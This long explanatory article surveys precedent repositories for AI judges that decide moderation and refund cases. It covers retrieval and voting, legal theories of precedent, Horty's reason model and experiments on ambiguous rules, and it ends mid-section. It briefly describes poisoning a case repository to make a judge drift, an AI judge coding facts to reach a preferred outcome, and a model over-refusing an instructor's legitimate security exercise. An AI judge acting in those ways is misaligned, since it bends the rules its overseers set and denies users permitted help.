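# Precedent repositories for AI judges: using past decisions to interpret fixed rules

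## What a precedent repository is and how an AI judge uses one

A precedent repository is a collection of decided cases that an AI judge searches when deciding a new one. An AI judge here is a language model, or a system built on one, that decides whether something meets a rule, such as whether a post breaks a platform's content policy or whether a customer qualifies for a refund. The text of the rules is fixed, and the repository records how someone applied it to particular facts. Judges in common-law courts have long read earlier judgments alongside statutes, and since 2023 researchers have built several versions of this practice for language models.

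Suppose a platform has this rule against harassment: "Do not target a person with abuse or encourage others to do so." A user posts a screenshot of a restaurant owner's rude reply to a bad review, adds the owner's name, and writes, "Maybe everyone should let him know what they think." The post contains no insult. The word "encourage" does not settle whether the post invites criticism of a business, which is allowed, or invites a few thousand strangers to shout at one man, which the rule is meant to stop.

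A better drafter could write a rule that handles this post, but could not anticipate every later one. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave two reasons, which Caputo (2026) applies to AI in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*. People who write rules for the future suffer from "relative ignorance of fact", meaning they do not know which situations will come up, and "relative indeterminacy of aim", meaning they have not yet decided what they would want in those situations. Precise wording does not help much, since even a carefully drafted rule becomes ambiguous when applied to new facts, as *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues. Even a clear rule can give the wrong result. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, imagine an instructor who wants students to attack a simple, self-hosted website as a security exercise.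 A model that follows the rule "refuse all cyberattack generation" would refuse to help the instructor.

A close call is a case that the written rules do not clearly decide. To find close calls, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, wrote 310 requests under nine paraphrased public policies, gave each one to the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash four times, and kept the 65 that it approved between 25% and 75% of the time. In one request, an Airbnb guest wants money back because the hot water runs out after about ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that do not function but excludes minor inconveniences, and DeepSeek approved the request in three of six decisions. Some of this variation is noise in the model, since only 24 of the 65 requests stayed within the 25% to 75% range over 34 further decisions each. But much of it comes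 from the policy text. Three human annotators judged 40 of the requests and found that the policy did not directly decide 35 of them.

### What a case record holds

A precedent is a previously decided case that the judge sees or uses when it decides a new one. An invented record under the harassment rule might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Use to a later judge |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Post shows a landlord's message to a tenant, names him, gives his phone number and says "give him a call" | Comparison with the new case |
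| Outcome | Remove | The answer to follow, if the case applies |
| Reasons | The phone number turned a complaint into a means of reaching him | Shows which fact mattered |
| Rule version | Harassment policy, version 3 | Shows whether the text has changed since |
| Date | March 2026 | Shows how old the judgment is |
| Author | Human reviewer, appeals team | Shows whose authority stands behind it |

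Actual systems keep less than this, or keep other things. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe CaseLaw, a moderation system developed at the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu. Each record contains the original content, a structured summary, a numerical representation for searching, the recorded outcome (or label), the rationale, and a similarity threshold that controls when the case may count as a precedent. It doesn't include a date, an author or a rule version. The precedents in the experiments of Yao and colleagues contain only a fact sheet followed by one line with the decision.

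The missing fields matter more as a collection ages. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) used past moderation decisions from three Reddit communities, and had to look up archived copies of each community's guidelines to make sure that nobody had added or removed rules during the period the cases covered. Recording the rule version with each case would have made this check unnecessary. The author field lets a reader distinguish an experienced reviewer's label from one the AI judge produced itself.

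### From a new case to a decision

The first step is retrieval. A text-embedding model converts a passage into a long list of numbers, a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors z and w:

cos(z, w) = (z · w) / (|z| |w|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. A nearest-neighbor search ranks the stored cases by this number and returns the top k. Chen and Zhang retrieve 15 cases, and Lu and colleagues retrieve 16 from a library of 40,000. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) uses five, and for one of its datasets it accepts only cases from the same Reddit community, because communities have different rules.

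An embedding captures how much two texts resemble each other in general, but the judge needs cases that resemble the new one in the respects that matter under the rule. The restaurant post, for example, probably lies close to many harmless restaurant reviews. CaseLaw therefore runs every post through a trained extraction model before embedding it. The extractor keeps six to eight suspicious phrases word for word and adds a short statement of the main claim, the topic, the subtopic and the type of expression. In a test on 2,000 posts about hostility between men and women, 66.0% of "safe" verdicts were correct when Lu and colleagues embedded the raw posts, compared with 85.6% when they embedded the extracted fields. They also found that a general-purpose model extracts these fields inconsistently. When they used GPT-6.1 Sol as the extractor, the five nearest precedents changed between runs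 for 11.6% of safe posts.

Next the judge has to sort the retrieved cases, since a similar case is not always a precedent. In Chen and Zhang's procedure, a retrieved case counts as a precedent if its circumstances are similar enough to support the same decision. It "doesn't apply" if some critical fact differs and the earlier argument would not carry over. Lawyers call this second finding distinguishing. Distinguishing a case does not imply the opposite outcome, since the involvement of a minor, for example, may change the whole argument without changing the result. The restaurant post contains no phone number, so a judge could distinguish the landlord case, whose stated reasons rely on one.

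When a language model does the sorting, it reads one retrieved case at a time, together with the old decision, and answers "relevant" or "not relevant". Chen and Zhang's instruction to their model is looser than their own definition. It counts a past decision as relevant if the new comment shows "some similarities" to the old one, which is true of the restaurant post and nearly any complaint about a business. CaseLaw instead sorts by similarity score. A stored case may vote only if its similarity to the new post reaches that case's own threshold. Cases that depend on hints and implication get higher thresholds, so they apply only to very close matches.

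Both systems then decide by counting votes. If the system retrieves 16 cases for the restaurant post and seven pass the sorting, five with the outcome "remove" and two with "keep", the post is removed. Chen and Zhang break ties in favor of the single closest precedent, while CaseLaw compares the average similarity on each side. The more important difference arises when no case passes. CaseLaw sends the post to a person. Chen and Zhang's procedure treats all the retrieved cases as tied at zero votes, so it follows the nearest one even though the judge has just found that it does not apply. That is tolerable in an experiment, where every item needs an answer, but in a working system it would hide the posts for which the repository has no applicable precedent.

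Yao and colleagues' model reads the written criteria, the new facts and three precedents together, and returns a decision with a one-sentence reason. The method uses no vote. It leaves room for argument about which facts matter, but no formula sets how much the past outcomes count.

The last step, adding the AI judge's new decisions to the repository, is optional and is known as write-back. A court's decision becomes material for later courts as soon as the judge has given reasons, as Caputo describes, but somebody has to choose whether to add an AI judge's decisions. Write-back keeps the repository growing at almost no cost, but it also allows a wrong decision to serve as precedent for later ones. The CaseLaw library avoids this problem by using labels from 20 expert moderators.

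### Replacing, accompanying or revising the rules

CaseLaw goes furthest in replacing rules with precedents. The system never receives the policy, and it uses no language model after retrieval. People change the policy by changing the labels. Lu and colleagues built a benchmark of 50,000 posts in which a policy revision altered the labels of 10,000, and they did not change their extractor, search or voting rule. The labelers still have to know the new policy, but the system has no text against which to check a vote. Lu and colleagues warn that an outcome can win simply because the library holds more cases with that outcome, and that a cluster of near-identical cases multiplies any mistake its annotators made.

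In a second design, the precedents supplement the rules, which take priority. In the refund experiments of Yao and colleagues, the standing instruction tells the model to apply the written criteria, and the model receives past cases as the result of a database lookup. According to Caputo, a model told only to be just and fair falls back on whatever those words meant in its training data. If it also has examples of just and fair decisions, it can look for the pattern in them, and its developers, who chose the examples, can better predict what it will do. Caputo concedes that the model still reads the examples through its own prior sense of fairness, so precedents reduce the room for interpretation but don't eliminate it. Jin and colleagues also combine short rules with illustrative cases, but they use the cases in training, which leaves no separate record that an operator could later correct.

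Precedents can also be used to revise the rules. The judge still applies the text, and the cases are evidence about what it should say. *PolicyPad* (2025) describes 19 workshops in which nine mental-health experts started from example queries to a chatbot and worked toward a policy for answering them. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people on how its models should behave, compared their views with its Model Spec (its written rules for model behavior), and changed the document in places where the two disagreed. In both projects, people decided what the rules should say. In *CHAIRO* (2026), a language model induces moderation rules from similar past cases and their outcomes without a human decision in between, and those rules are then used in a further round of training.

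### Binding precedents and mere examples

A binding precedent is a past case whose outcome the judge must adopt once it finds that the case applies. Caputo quotes the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah on the central point, that a system of precedent makes judges follow some decisions they disagree with. If a past case is only an example, the judge may learn from it and still decide the other way.

Chen and Zhang had people work under both arrangements with the same retrieved cases. In the binding version, the cases a participant marked as precedents determined the outcome by vote. In the other version, the participant reviewed the cases and decided freely. In four of the five groups, only the binding version beat written guidelines by a statistically significant margin.

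Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, takes a position in between. According to CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, the board's charter makes earlier decisions "highly persuasive" when the facts and policies are substantially similar, while the resolution of each case binds the company. Anyone who wants to depart from a persuasive precedent has to justify doing so.

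Any system of binding precedent needs ways to avoid following a past decision. One is distinguishing, which means finding that the new case differs in a relevant way, and it leaves the precedent in force. The other is overruling, in which someone with the authority to do so declares that the precedent no longer counts. In CaseLaw, overruling a precedent means editing a label. Chen and Zhang's procedure has no way to overrule one, because it treats past judgments as a reliable source of truth.

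### Building a repository from nothing

A developer who wants to govern how a chatbot answers legal questions has no past cases to start from, unlike a platform with years of moderation logs. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to create them. OpenAI gave the project and nine others $100,000 each (OpenAI, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program*, 2024).

The process begins with seed cases. Feng and colleagues collected 33 questions, many from a Reddit forum for legal advice. In one, the owner of a popular mobile game that shows ads and sells user data asks what the company's legal strategy should be. Feng and colleagues then held six online workshops in August 2023, where 20 legal experts saw the questions next to five kinds of answer, from a content warning or a refusal through general advice to a specific answer with facts. The experts discussed which kind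 was appropriate and what would change their minds. For the mobile game, they wanted to know where the company operates, whether children play, what sort of data it collects, and whether the advertisers collect data too. Feng and colleagues call such considerations dimensions, and their *Case Repositories* poster reports 28 of them. According to University of Washington's *To Advise or Not to Advise?*, only three concern law as such, while 16 concern the user and the query, five concern what the AI can do, and four concern consequences. *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024), the later full report on the workshops, counts seven sessions and consolidates the list to 25 dimensions.

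Feng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a seed case, one dimension to vary and the number of variants they wanted. For the mobile game case, with the advertisers' data collection as the dimension, GPT-4 wrote three variants in which the advertisers collect no data, collect it and keep it to themselves, or collect it and share it with the company. Members of the public then rate each kind of answer to each variant on five-point scales for appropriateness, harm to themselves, and harm to others who might ask the same question. They can also repair variants that make no sense. Cases that leave people indifferent, or that lack key details, make poor precedents.

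The ratings would turn a set of questions into a set of precedents, but they are the least developed part of the project. On its project page, the University of Washington team describes them as a pilot still under way. The project showed how to generate cases that cover a domain systematically, but it left open whether the public would agree on the outcomes. Any agreement might also be short-lived, because many of the ten teams that OpenAI funded found that public opinion on such questions changed frequently, even from day to day.

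### Freezing and drift

A repository can fail over time as its precedents become outdated, meaning they were right when made but are wrong under the current rules or circumstances. For example, an old ruling that "let him know what you think" is harmless may date from a time when only a few dozen readers would have acted on it. If software now lets each of them send a thousand messages, the ruling is wrong, and a judge bound by it will repeat the error in every similar case.

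A judge that is free to extend its precedents risks the opposite failure, drift, in which its interpretation moves away from the meaning of the written rules or the intent of the people who set them. Suppose the judge removes the restaurant post because it resembles the landlord post, and stores that decision as a new precedent. The next post names a restaurant owner but doesn't ask anyone to do anything. The judge removes it too, because it resembles the restaurant post, and then removes an ordinary bad review that names the chef. Each decision follows a similar precedent, but the platform ends up forbidding criticism of named people under a harassment rule whose text has not changed. An attacker who can insert or alter stored cases, a technique known as poisoning, can produce the same result faster.

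## What legal theory and formal models say precedent can fix

Courts have faced both freezing and drift for centuries, and legal theorists disagree about how far past decisions can prevent either. Much of the disagreement is about which features of an old case carry over to a new one, and who is entitled to decide this. Formal models of precedent replace the judge's opinion with sets and rankings. They omit most of the detail of a real case, but we can use them to work out exactly which future decisions a stored case controls.

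### Rules, analogies and principles

A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a truck, but its wording does not settle whether it covers an ambulance on its way to a patient. Hart called general language "open textured" for this reason. In Caputo's account, Hart thought that a judge deciding such a case makes a "fresh choice between open alternatives". Where later judges follow precedent, that choice becomes part of the rule's meaning, and fewer cases remain unclear as decisions accumulate. The basic argument for a precedent repository is that it makes a rule more definite without changing its text.

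However, Hart thought that an example alone leaves unclear which of its features matter. He imagined a father who takes off his hat on entering a church and tells his son to do the same. The boy cannot tell from the gesture alone which parts of it to copy, such as whether it matters which hand his father used. A judge who reads the landlord precedent has the same difficulty. The platform may have removed that post because it included a phone number, because it said "give him a call", or because it made a private dispute public. A written reason helps, but its words have borderline cases too.

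The American legal scholar Edward Levi described in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1948) how judges proceed anyway. They notice a likeness between two cases, state a rule that covers both, and apply it, so the rule changes a little with each use. Levi traced this through manufacturers' liability to people who had not bought from them directly. In 1852 a New York court held a seller liable for mislabeled poison, as an exception for dangerous articles. Later courts extended the exception to a scaffold, a coffee urn and, in 1916, a car with a defective wheel, by which point little remained of the original rule against such liability. Each step resembled the one before it, as in the harassment decisions that ended with the removal of an ordinary bad review, but most lawyers regard the change in liability law as progress. So we need a standard outside the chain of analogies to tell whether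 the law has adapted or drifted. Unlike an AI judge, the judges in Levi's example were developing common law and had no fixed text to follow.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein sees this step-by-step reasoning as a strength. According to Caputo, Sunstein thinks that lawyers mostly reason from "low-level" principles, which cover a narrow range of cases and don't address deep questions. This lets people reach what Sunstein calls incompletely theorized agreements. One person wants the landlord post removed to protect privacy and another to prevent intimidation, but they agree that it should be removed and can treat that decision as a fixed point. A platform whose users will never agree on a theory of free speech might still collect many of these decisions.

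However, any two things resemble each other in countless ways, so drawing an analogy requires a theory of which resemblances matter. Sunstein acknowledges that analogical reasoning depends on "an apparatus that it is unable to produce", but he replies that general principles constrain judges even less. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld compulsory sterilization. On Sunstein's reading, Holmes started from a very broad principle of public welfare and used analogies to support it, without testing it against narrower principles that also explained the earlier cases. Sunstein later conceded that choosing among analogies requires some principle.

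Ronald Dworkin, the philosopher most associated with the opposite view, started from principles. His ideal judge lists possible interpretations of the past cases and discards any that do not fit most of the important cases. The judge then chooses the remaining interpretation that shows the whole body of law in its best moral light. Two readings fit the landlord precedent equally well. One forbids publishing someone's phone number, and the other forbids directing readers at a named person. Only the second covers the restaurant post. On Dworkin's view, a judge has to choose between them by asking what the harassment rule is for.

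Dworkin's method specifies the question a judge should ask but does not make the answer predictable. Dworkin admitted that judges end up with individual rules of thumb and that balancing principles becomes "a matter of feel or instinct rather than analysis". He and Sunstein disagree about where a judge should look for guidance when past cases don't settle a decision. They agree that past cases alone seldom determine a new decision, which matters more for a precedent repository than their disagreement.

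### From legal theory to AI

Caputo pairs each theory with a way of training AI. Dworkin's corresponds to Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model judges and revises its own answers against written principles. Sunstein's corresponds to the case repositories of Feng and colleagues. Researchers at Anthropic found that a model trained with Constitutional AI on a single principle, roughly "do what is good for humanity", behaved rather well, but they warned that such a principle leaves the AI system to interpret it. A case repository provides concrete interpretations but doesn't identify which features of its cases matter.

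Caputo therefore proposes to combine them. Members of the public would choose principles, a language model would generate test cases for them, and the same people would decide the cases. If people who had chosen different principles agreed on a case, the repository would record an incompletely theorized agreement. Some principles would rank above others, so that a model could determine, for example, when protecting a minority takes priority over the wishes of the majority. The proposal is plausible but untested, and Caputo calls for experiments.

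It also takes the choice of dimensions away from the legal experts to whom Feng and colleagues gave it. Caputo objects that relying on experts builds their view of relevance into the repository before anyone else has a say. He would let the model vary the cases more freely. But cases can vary in far more ways than people can rate, and Caputo recognizes that covering nearly all the possibilities is impracticable, so somebody still has to narrow them down. If neither experts nor the public do it, the choice falls to the developers of the model that writes the cases, or of the embedding model that later retrieves them.

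### Who may set a precedent

In a court system, a decision gets its force from the court that made it. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) treats one case as a potentially binding precedent for another if it is relevant, was decided earlier, and came from a court with authority over the court now deciding. For example, a UK Supreme Court decision can bind the High Court, but not the other way round. The precedent is only potentially binding because there are exceptions in which it loses its force.

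A platform could set up the same hierarchy, with the decisions of its human appeals team binding the AI judge and the AI judge's own decisions binding nobody, or only itself. Each record would then need to include who made the decision and when, which the CaseLaw records do not. Their authority comes from belonging to a library labeled entirely by expert moderators.

That may be enough for rules that govern a single company's product. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, argues that it is not enough for AI systems that decide who gets a loan or whose speech people can see. When a company both writes and interprets the principles, it makes political choices for people who have no say in them. Abiri proposes that a small group draft an AI constitution after public hearings and consultations, and that the public then ratify it. Developers would have to train every sufficiently powerful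 model in the country on it.

An "AI Court" would interpret this constitution. Anyone who believed an AI system had violated it could bring a case, and the court would publish its ruling in a repository of precedents. Abiri's example is a lending system that turns down qualified applicants from certain minority neighborhoods more often than white applicants with similar finances. Developers would train later models on the ruling, and those models could cite it when making similar decisions. A rejected applicant could then argue that the cited case was different or that the court had decided it wrongly.

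Abiri calls the proposal a thought experiment and names several obstacles. AI companies operate in many countries and may not want to train a separate model for each constitution. In the United States, a court might treat the training requirement as compelled speech. Developers also cannot keep retraining models that are already in use, so the rulings would mainly influence new ones. This last problem is smaller for an AI judge that retrieves precedents while deciding, because a ruling, even a mistaken one, can take effect as soon as someone stores it.

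Caputo suggests a further check, modeled on Congress's power to undo a court's interpretation by passing a law. Through public deliberation, people would oversee both how models extend old cases to new ones and the outcomes of the cases. Without such a check, an AI Court could drift like any other judge, and its decisions would carry more authority.

### Ambiguities that a model settles silently

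All these proposals assume that somebody notices when a rule is unclear. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) argues that language models often prevent this. "Ambiguity collapse" occurs when a term has several legitimate interpretations and a model adopts one of them. This bypasses the discussion people would normally have to settle the term's meaning, and the user sees what looks like a plain application of the rule.

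One example from Gur-Arieh and colleagues is an American insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked a language model about the word's ordinary meaning, and it answered that the installation could be considered part of landscaping. Their main objection is that this answer assumed there was one correct meaning to report, rather than that the model might be wrong. A judge would normally compare the competing definitions, choose one, and publish reasons that a higher court could reject or a later court could distinguish.

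Better definitions solve only part of this problem. They can remove ambiguity, for example by saying whether "harmful" refers to physical or emotional harm, but they leave vagueness, because somebody still has to decide how much emotional harm counts as harmful. Greater consistency doesn't solve it either. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which several judge models applied Anthropic's constitutional rules and disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what would benefit humanity. The experimenters treated the disagreement as a defect to reduce. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think it reflects a real choice among defensible moral views, and that agreement might be worse because it would conceal the choice.

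This is a serious objection to precedent repositories in particular, since people build them partly to make decisions more consistent. Once a collection contains an early reading of a vague term, later decisions repeat it, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call interpretive lock-in. Courts can limit this effect by deciding a case on narrow grounds or by declining to decide a question that is still under public debate. An AI judge can do something similar by passing a case to a person, as CaseLaw does when no stored case is close enough. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe a moderation process in which a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the people who write the policy.

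They also tentatively suggest precedents as a remedy. A model could say whether a new post is more like an example that the platform allowed or one that it prohibited, and explain why. The explanation matters most. The precedents in Yao and colleagues' experiments include no reasons, so a reader can see the outcome but has no argument to dispute. Storing reasons would help, but it cannot guarantee openness. A model may cite a precedent that had little influence on its answer, and Abiri concedes that published principles do little to reveal how an AI system reached a particular decision. A repository with reasons does still give people a specific decision to challenge and the name of whoever is responsible for it.

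### The reason model of precedent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* separates following an old case because the new one is the same from following it because the new one is merely similar. No two cases are identical, so a theory of binding precedent has to explain what "the same" means. One answer starts from the legal philosopher Grant Lamond's argument in *Do precedents create rules?* (2005) that precedents do not create rules. Instead, a precedent records how a court weighed the reasons in one case, and later courts must treat that weighing as correct. This account explains how a judge can distinguish a case while accepting the old weighing, by pointing to a reason that was not part of it.

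The philosopher John Horty turned this idea into a logic. His paper *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011) aims to explain how earlier decisions can constrain later courts and still leave them some freedom. Horty and the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon developed what researchers now call the reason model, which has four basic notions.

- A factor is a relevant fact that always favors the same side.
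- A fact set, X, contains all the factors present in a case.
- A reason is a set of factors that all favor one side.
- A stored case consists of a fact set X, an outcome, and a reason U from X on which the judge based that outcome.

Each case implies a ranking of reasons. Let V be any reason for the winning side and W any reason for the losing side. The case ranks V above W when

W ⊆ X and U ⊆ V

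The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The first condition requires that the losing factors were present, so the judge had the chance to weigh them. The second requires that V include at least the reason that won. A collection of cases is inconsistent if it ranks some V above some W and also ranks W above V. If the collection is consistent, a new decision is permitted as long as adding it keeps the collection consistent.

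Under these definitions, an old case controls a new one if the new case contains the old case's winning reason and has no factor favoring the losing side that was absent from the old case. The new case is then at least as strong for the winning side, so the judge must decide it the same way.

### A worked example

Suppose a platform describes each possible harassment case by five factors. Three favor removing the post: it targets a named person (R1), it contains an insult (R2), and it repeats earlier posts about the same person (R3). Two favor keeping it: the target is a public figure (K1), and the post quotes the target to criticize what they said (K2). Each factor is either present or absent, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible fact sets.

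In the first case, a post names and insults a public figure. Its fact set is {R1, R2, K1}, and the judge removes the post because of {R1, R2}. This decision controls the four fact sets that contain R1 and R2 but not K2, since R3 and K1 may each be present or absent.

The second post also quotes the public figure, so its fact set is {R1, R2, K1, K2}. The judge keeps it because of {K2}. The first case allows this because its judge never weighed K2 against anything. The new decision controls every fact set that contains K2 but not R3. R1, R2 and K1 may each be present or absent, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 fact sets, none of which the first case had settled. Together, the two cases fix 12 of the 32 outcomes.

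How the second decision constrains later cases depends on the judge's reason as well as the outcome. The judge could not have kept the second post because of {K1} alone, since the first case already ranks {R1, R2} above {K1}. Keeping it because of {K1, K2} would have been permitted but would have fixed only four more fact sets, those containing both factors. If a repository records no reasons, the cautious assumption is that every factor on the winning side was necessary. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) describes this as the result model, a special case of the reason model. A repository that stores only outcomes therefore constrains future decisions less than one that also stores reasons.

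Twenty fact sets remain open, and 13 of them contain factors on both sides. The other seven have factors on one side only or none, but they also count as open until a precedent settles them. A third post names and insults someone, repeats earlier posts, and quotes the target in order to criticize. Its fact set is {R1, R2, R3, K2}, for which the model permits either outcome.

| Case | Fact set | Decision and reason | Newly fixed fact sets | Total fixed |
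|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | {R1, R2, K1} | Remove, because of {R1, R2} | 4 | 4 |
| Second | {R1, R2, K1, K2} | Keep, because of {K2} | 8 | 12 |
| Third, if kept | {R1, R2, R3, K2} | Keep, because of {K2} | 8 | 20 |
| Third, if removed | {R1, R2, R3, K2} | Remove, because of {R3} | 7 | 19 |

If the judge keeps the third post, quoting becomes a complete defense. The platform must then keep posts with any of the 16 fact sets that contain K2, however often a user repeats the insults. If the judge removes it, repetition outweighs quoting whenever the target is not a public figure. The two policies are very different, but they give the same results in the first two cases, and neither violates any precedent.

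So the reason model protects settled cases from reversal but does not control which way a judge decides unsettled ones. The people who wrote the harassment rule may have wanted K2 to protect only news commentary. A judge who made it a complete defense would have departed from that intention in three steps, each of which would have passed a consistency check. A later decision would fail the check only if it tried to undo the result.

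### How facts become factors

All of this happens after someone has translated the post into factors. In a post that names and insults someone, the only disputed question might be whether it quotes the target "in order to criticize" (K2) or just to mock. If the judge leaves K2 out, the fact set is {R1, R2} and the first case requires removal, but if the judge includes it, the set is {R1, R2, K2} and the second case requires the platform to keep the post. A judge can therefore reach a preferred outcome by choosing how to code the post, without breaking or even distinguishing a precedent.

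*Dimensions and Precedential Constraint*, by Bench-Capon and Atkinson, treats translating facts into factors as a step that comes before precedent applies. Many facts are matters of degree, so someone must decide, for example, whether two posts about the same person count as repetition or whether it takes ten. If a platform raises that threshold from two to ten, many decisions change without any change to the stored cases. An AI judge may shift such a threshold without anyone choosing to, since Lu and colleagues found that a general-purpose model extracts a post's features inconsistently from one run to the next.

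The list of factors can also be incomplete. The restaurant post from the earlier example names the owner and quotes the rude reply to criticize it, so its fact set is {R1, K2}. The second case therefore requires the platform to keep the post. But the post was a close call because it invited people to let the owner "know what they think", and none of the five factors covers that. Someone could add a factor for encouraging others, but they would then have to check which old cases had it.

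A separate criticism, made in Bench-Capon and Atkinson's *Precedential Constraint*, is that the model should be applied to each issue in a case rather than to the case as a whole. The harassment rule raises two issues, whether a post abuses someone and whether it encourages others to do so. The fact that a post quotes a public figure may answer a charge of abuse but not a charge of encouraging others to abuse someone. If a judge weighs all the factors together, a keep factor that is relevant to one issue can block a precedent on the other. Separating the issues would make precedents apply more accurately, but somebody would have to decide which issue each factor belongs to, and that also requires interpretation.

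### When the stored cases already conflict

Horty's original test assumes that the stored cases are consistent, but a large set of human labels probably won't be. If the cases already conflict, the collection stays inconsistent whatever the judge decides, so the test would forbid every decision. *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (Canavotto, 2022) examines a more general version that Horty had suggested. Under this version, a judge may make any decision that adds no new conflict between reasons, even if the collection already contains conflicts.

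Suppose one moderator removed a post with the fact set {R1, R2, K1} because of {R1, R2}, and another kept a post with the same fact set because of {K1}. The collection now ranks each reason above the other. If a third post has exactly these factors, the judge may decide it either way. If the third post also repeats earlier posts, its fact set is {R1, R2, R3, K1}, and the judge must remove it, because ranking {K1} above {R1, R2, R3} would add a new contradiction with the first moderator's decision. If the third post instead contains no insult, its fact set is {R1, K1}, and the judge must keep it, because ranking {R1} above {K1} would add a new contradiction with the second moderator's decision. The two contradictory cases bear on 11 fact sets and fix the outcome for all but one.

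Canavotto proves that this holds in general. However inconsistent the collection is, at least one decision is always permitted, and a judge is never required to decide the same case both ways. The check is also practical, because Canavotto's shortcut compares the proposed decision only with the stored cases. For a library of 40,000 cases, the size of CaseLaw's, that takes at most 80,000 comparisons. Comparing every possible pair of opposing reasons would take about 268 million with 28 factors, the number of dimensions in the legal-advice project. Ordinary software can run the shortcut, so the language model could be used only to code the facts.

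Unlike a vote, the test gives repeated labels no extra weight. In CaseLaw, 15 removals outvote one decision to keep, whereas in the reason model, 15 identical cases imply the same ranking as one. The disadvantage is that one careless label can turn a settled outcome into an open one, even if a hundred careful labels support that outcome. The model confines the damage to the fact sets in which the cases conflict, but it cannot identify the mistaken case. A person with the authority to overrule would have to do that.

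### Where distinguishing and overruling lead

The reason model describes which steps a judge may take but not which ones judges will choose. The economists Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer published two models of that choice in 2007. In both, judges have policy preferences that can lead them away from the efficient rule. Changing the law takes effort, so judges do it only if the existing rule is far enough from the one they prefer. The two models differ in what kind of change a judge can make.

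In *The Evolution of Common Law*, judges change the law by distinguishing. The correct outcome depends on two facts, but the first court's rule mentions only one. A later judge can add the other fact but must keep the original. In the harassment example, the first rule might require removal after five messages to the same person, and a later judge might add that it also matters whether the recipient had asked the sender to stop. The later judge will probably adjust the new part to suit personal preferences, which makes the law worse, but the rule also becomes more precise because it now includes both relevant facts.

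Gennaioli and Shleifer find that the gain in precision outweighs the distortion on average, because the biases of different judges partly cancel out. They call this the Cardozo theorem, after the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who had expected the eccentricities of individual judges to balance one another. Disagreement even helps in this model, because if every judge were content with the first rule, nobody would make the effort to refine it. But the theorem shows only that the law improves on average, and much more demanding conditions have to hold for it to reach the fully efficient rule.

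*Overruling and the Instability of Law* models judges who can replace an old rule with a new one. For example, one judge sets the limit at three messages, the next raises it to ten, and a third returns it to three. No judge has added a relevant fact, so the rule changes without becoming more precise. Gennaioli and Shleifer find that such law is unstable and rarely converges on the efficient rule. Making overruling harder reduces the instability, but the law may then settle on whatever rule happened to be in place. They think the result justifies both respect for precedent and appeals courts' preference for distinguishing earlier cases over overruling them.

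The favorable result for distinguishing depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI judges. Biases cancel out only if judges lean in different directions. A platform that uses one language model for every decision has, in effect, a single judge, whose bias would enter each new distinction and accumulate. Using several models would help only if their biases differed, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that models built from similar data and methods may resolve vague terms in similar ways.

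The added fact must also be relevant. In the formal model it always is, because the model is defined so that the correct outcome depends on it. A language model can find some difference between any two posts, and a distinction based on a trivial difference makes the rules longer but no more accurate. The effort involved discourages human judges from drawing too many such distinctions, but a language model can write one in seconds. A platform that wanted the same restraint would have to impose it, for instance by requiring a person to approve every new distinction before it became a precedent.

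Gennaioli and Shleifer measure success against an efficient rule that they know because they defined it. For a written harassment policy, the corresponding standard is what its drafters intended, and they may not have formed an intention about close calls. The theorems therefore do not establish that precedent will converge in an actual institution. Finding out whether it does requires measuring both real courts and AI judges that add their own decisions to the repository.

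## Experiments comparing past decisions with written rules

A repository of past decisions takes work to build and maintain, and a platform could spend the same effort on writing clearer rules. Most experiments that compare past decisions with written rules favor past decisions, but most also take their correct answers from the same record as the past decisions, which gives them an advantage over the rules.

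### How far rules alone can go

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* reports a larger experiment with the judge models that disagreed so often about what would benefit humanity. The researchers took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023 and rephrased each as a command, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." They asked five open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families whether chatbot responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations, and for a rule about universal equality, this happened in more than 85% of them.

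Some of this disagreement probably has little to do with values. The conversations were a random sample, so many must have been irrelevant to the rule being applied. One rule requires a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. Under a literal reading, an answer about spreadsheet formulas breaks this rule because it doesn't oppose anything. The researchers point out that Constitutional AI has no step for checking whether a rule applies to a situation, so each judge has to handle this in its own way.

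The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If p(y) is the share of judges who give verdict y, then

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Entropy is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they split evenly between two verdicts. One dissenter among five judges gives 0.72.

One way to reduce disagreement is to tell every judge to read the rule the same way. The researchers wrote 12 such instructions based on methods that courts use to interpret statutes, such as reading the rule narrowly or broadly. On the five rules that divided the models most, entropy was at or near its highest when the judges had no instruction. Many of the instructions helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

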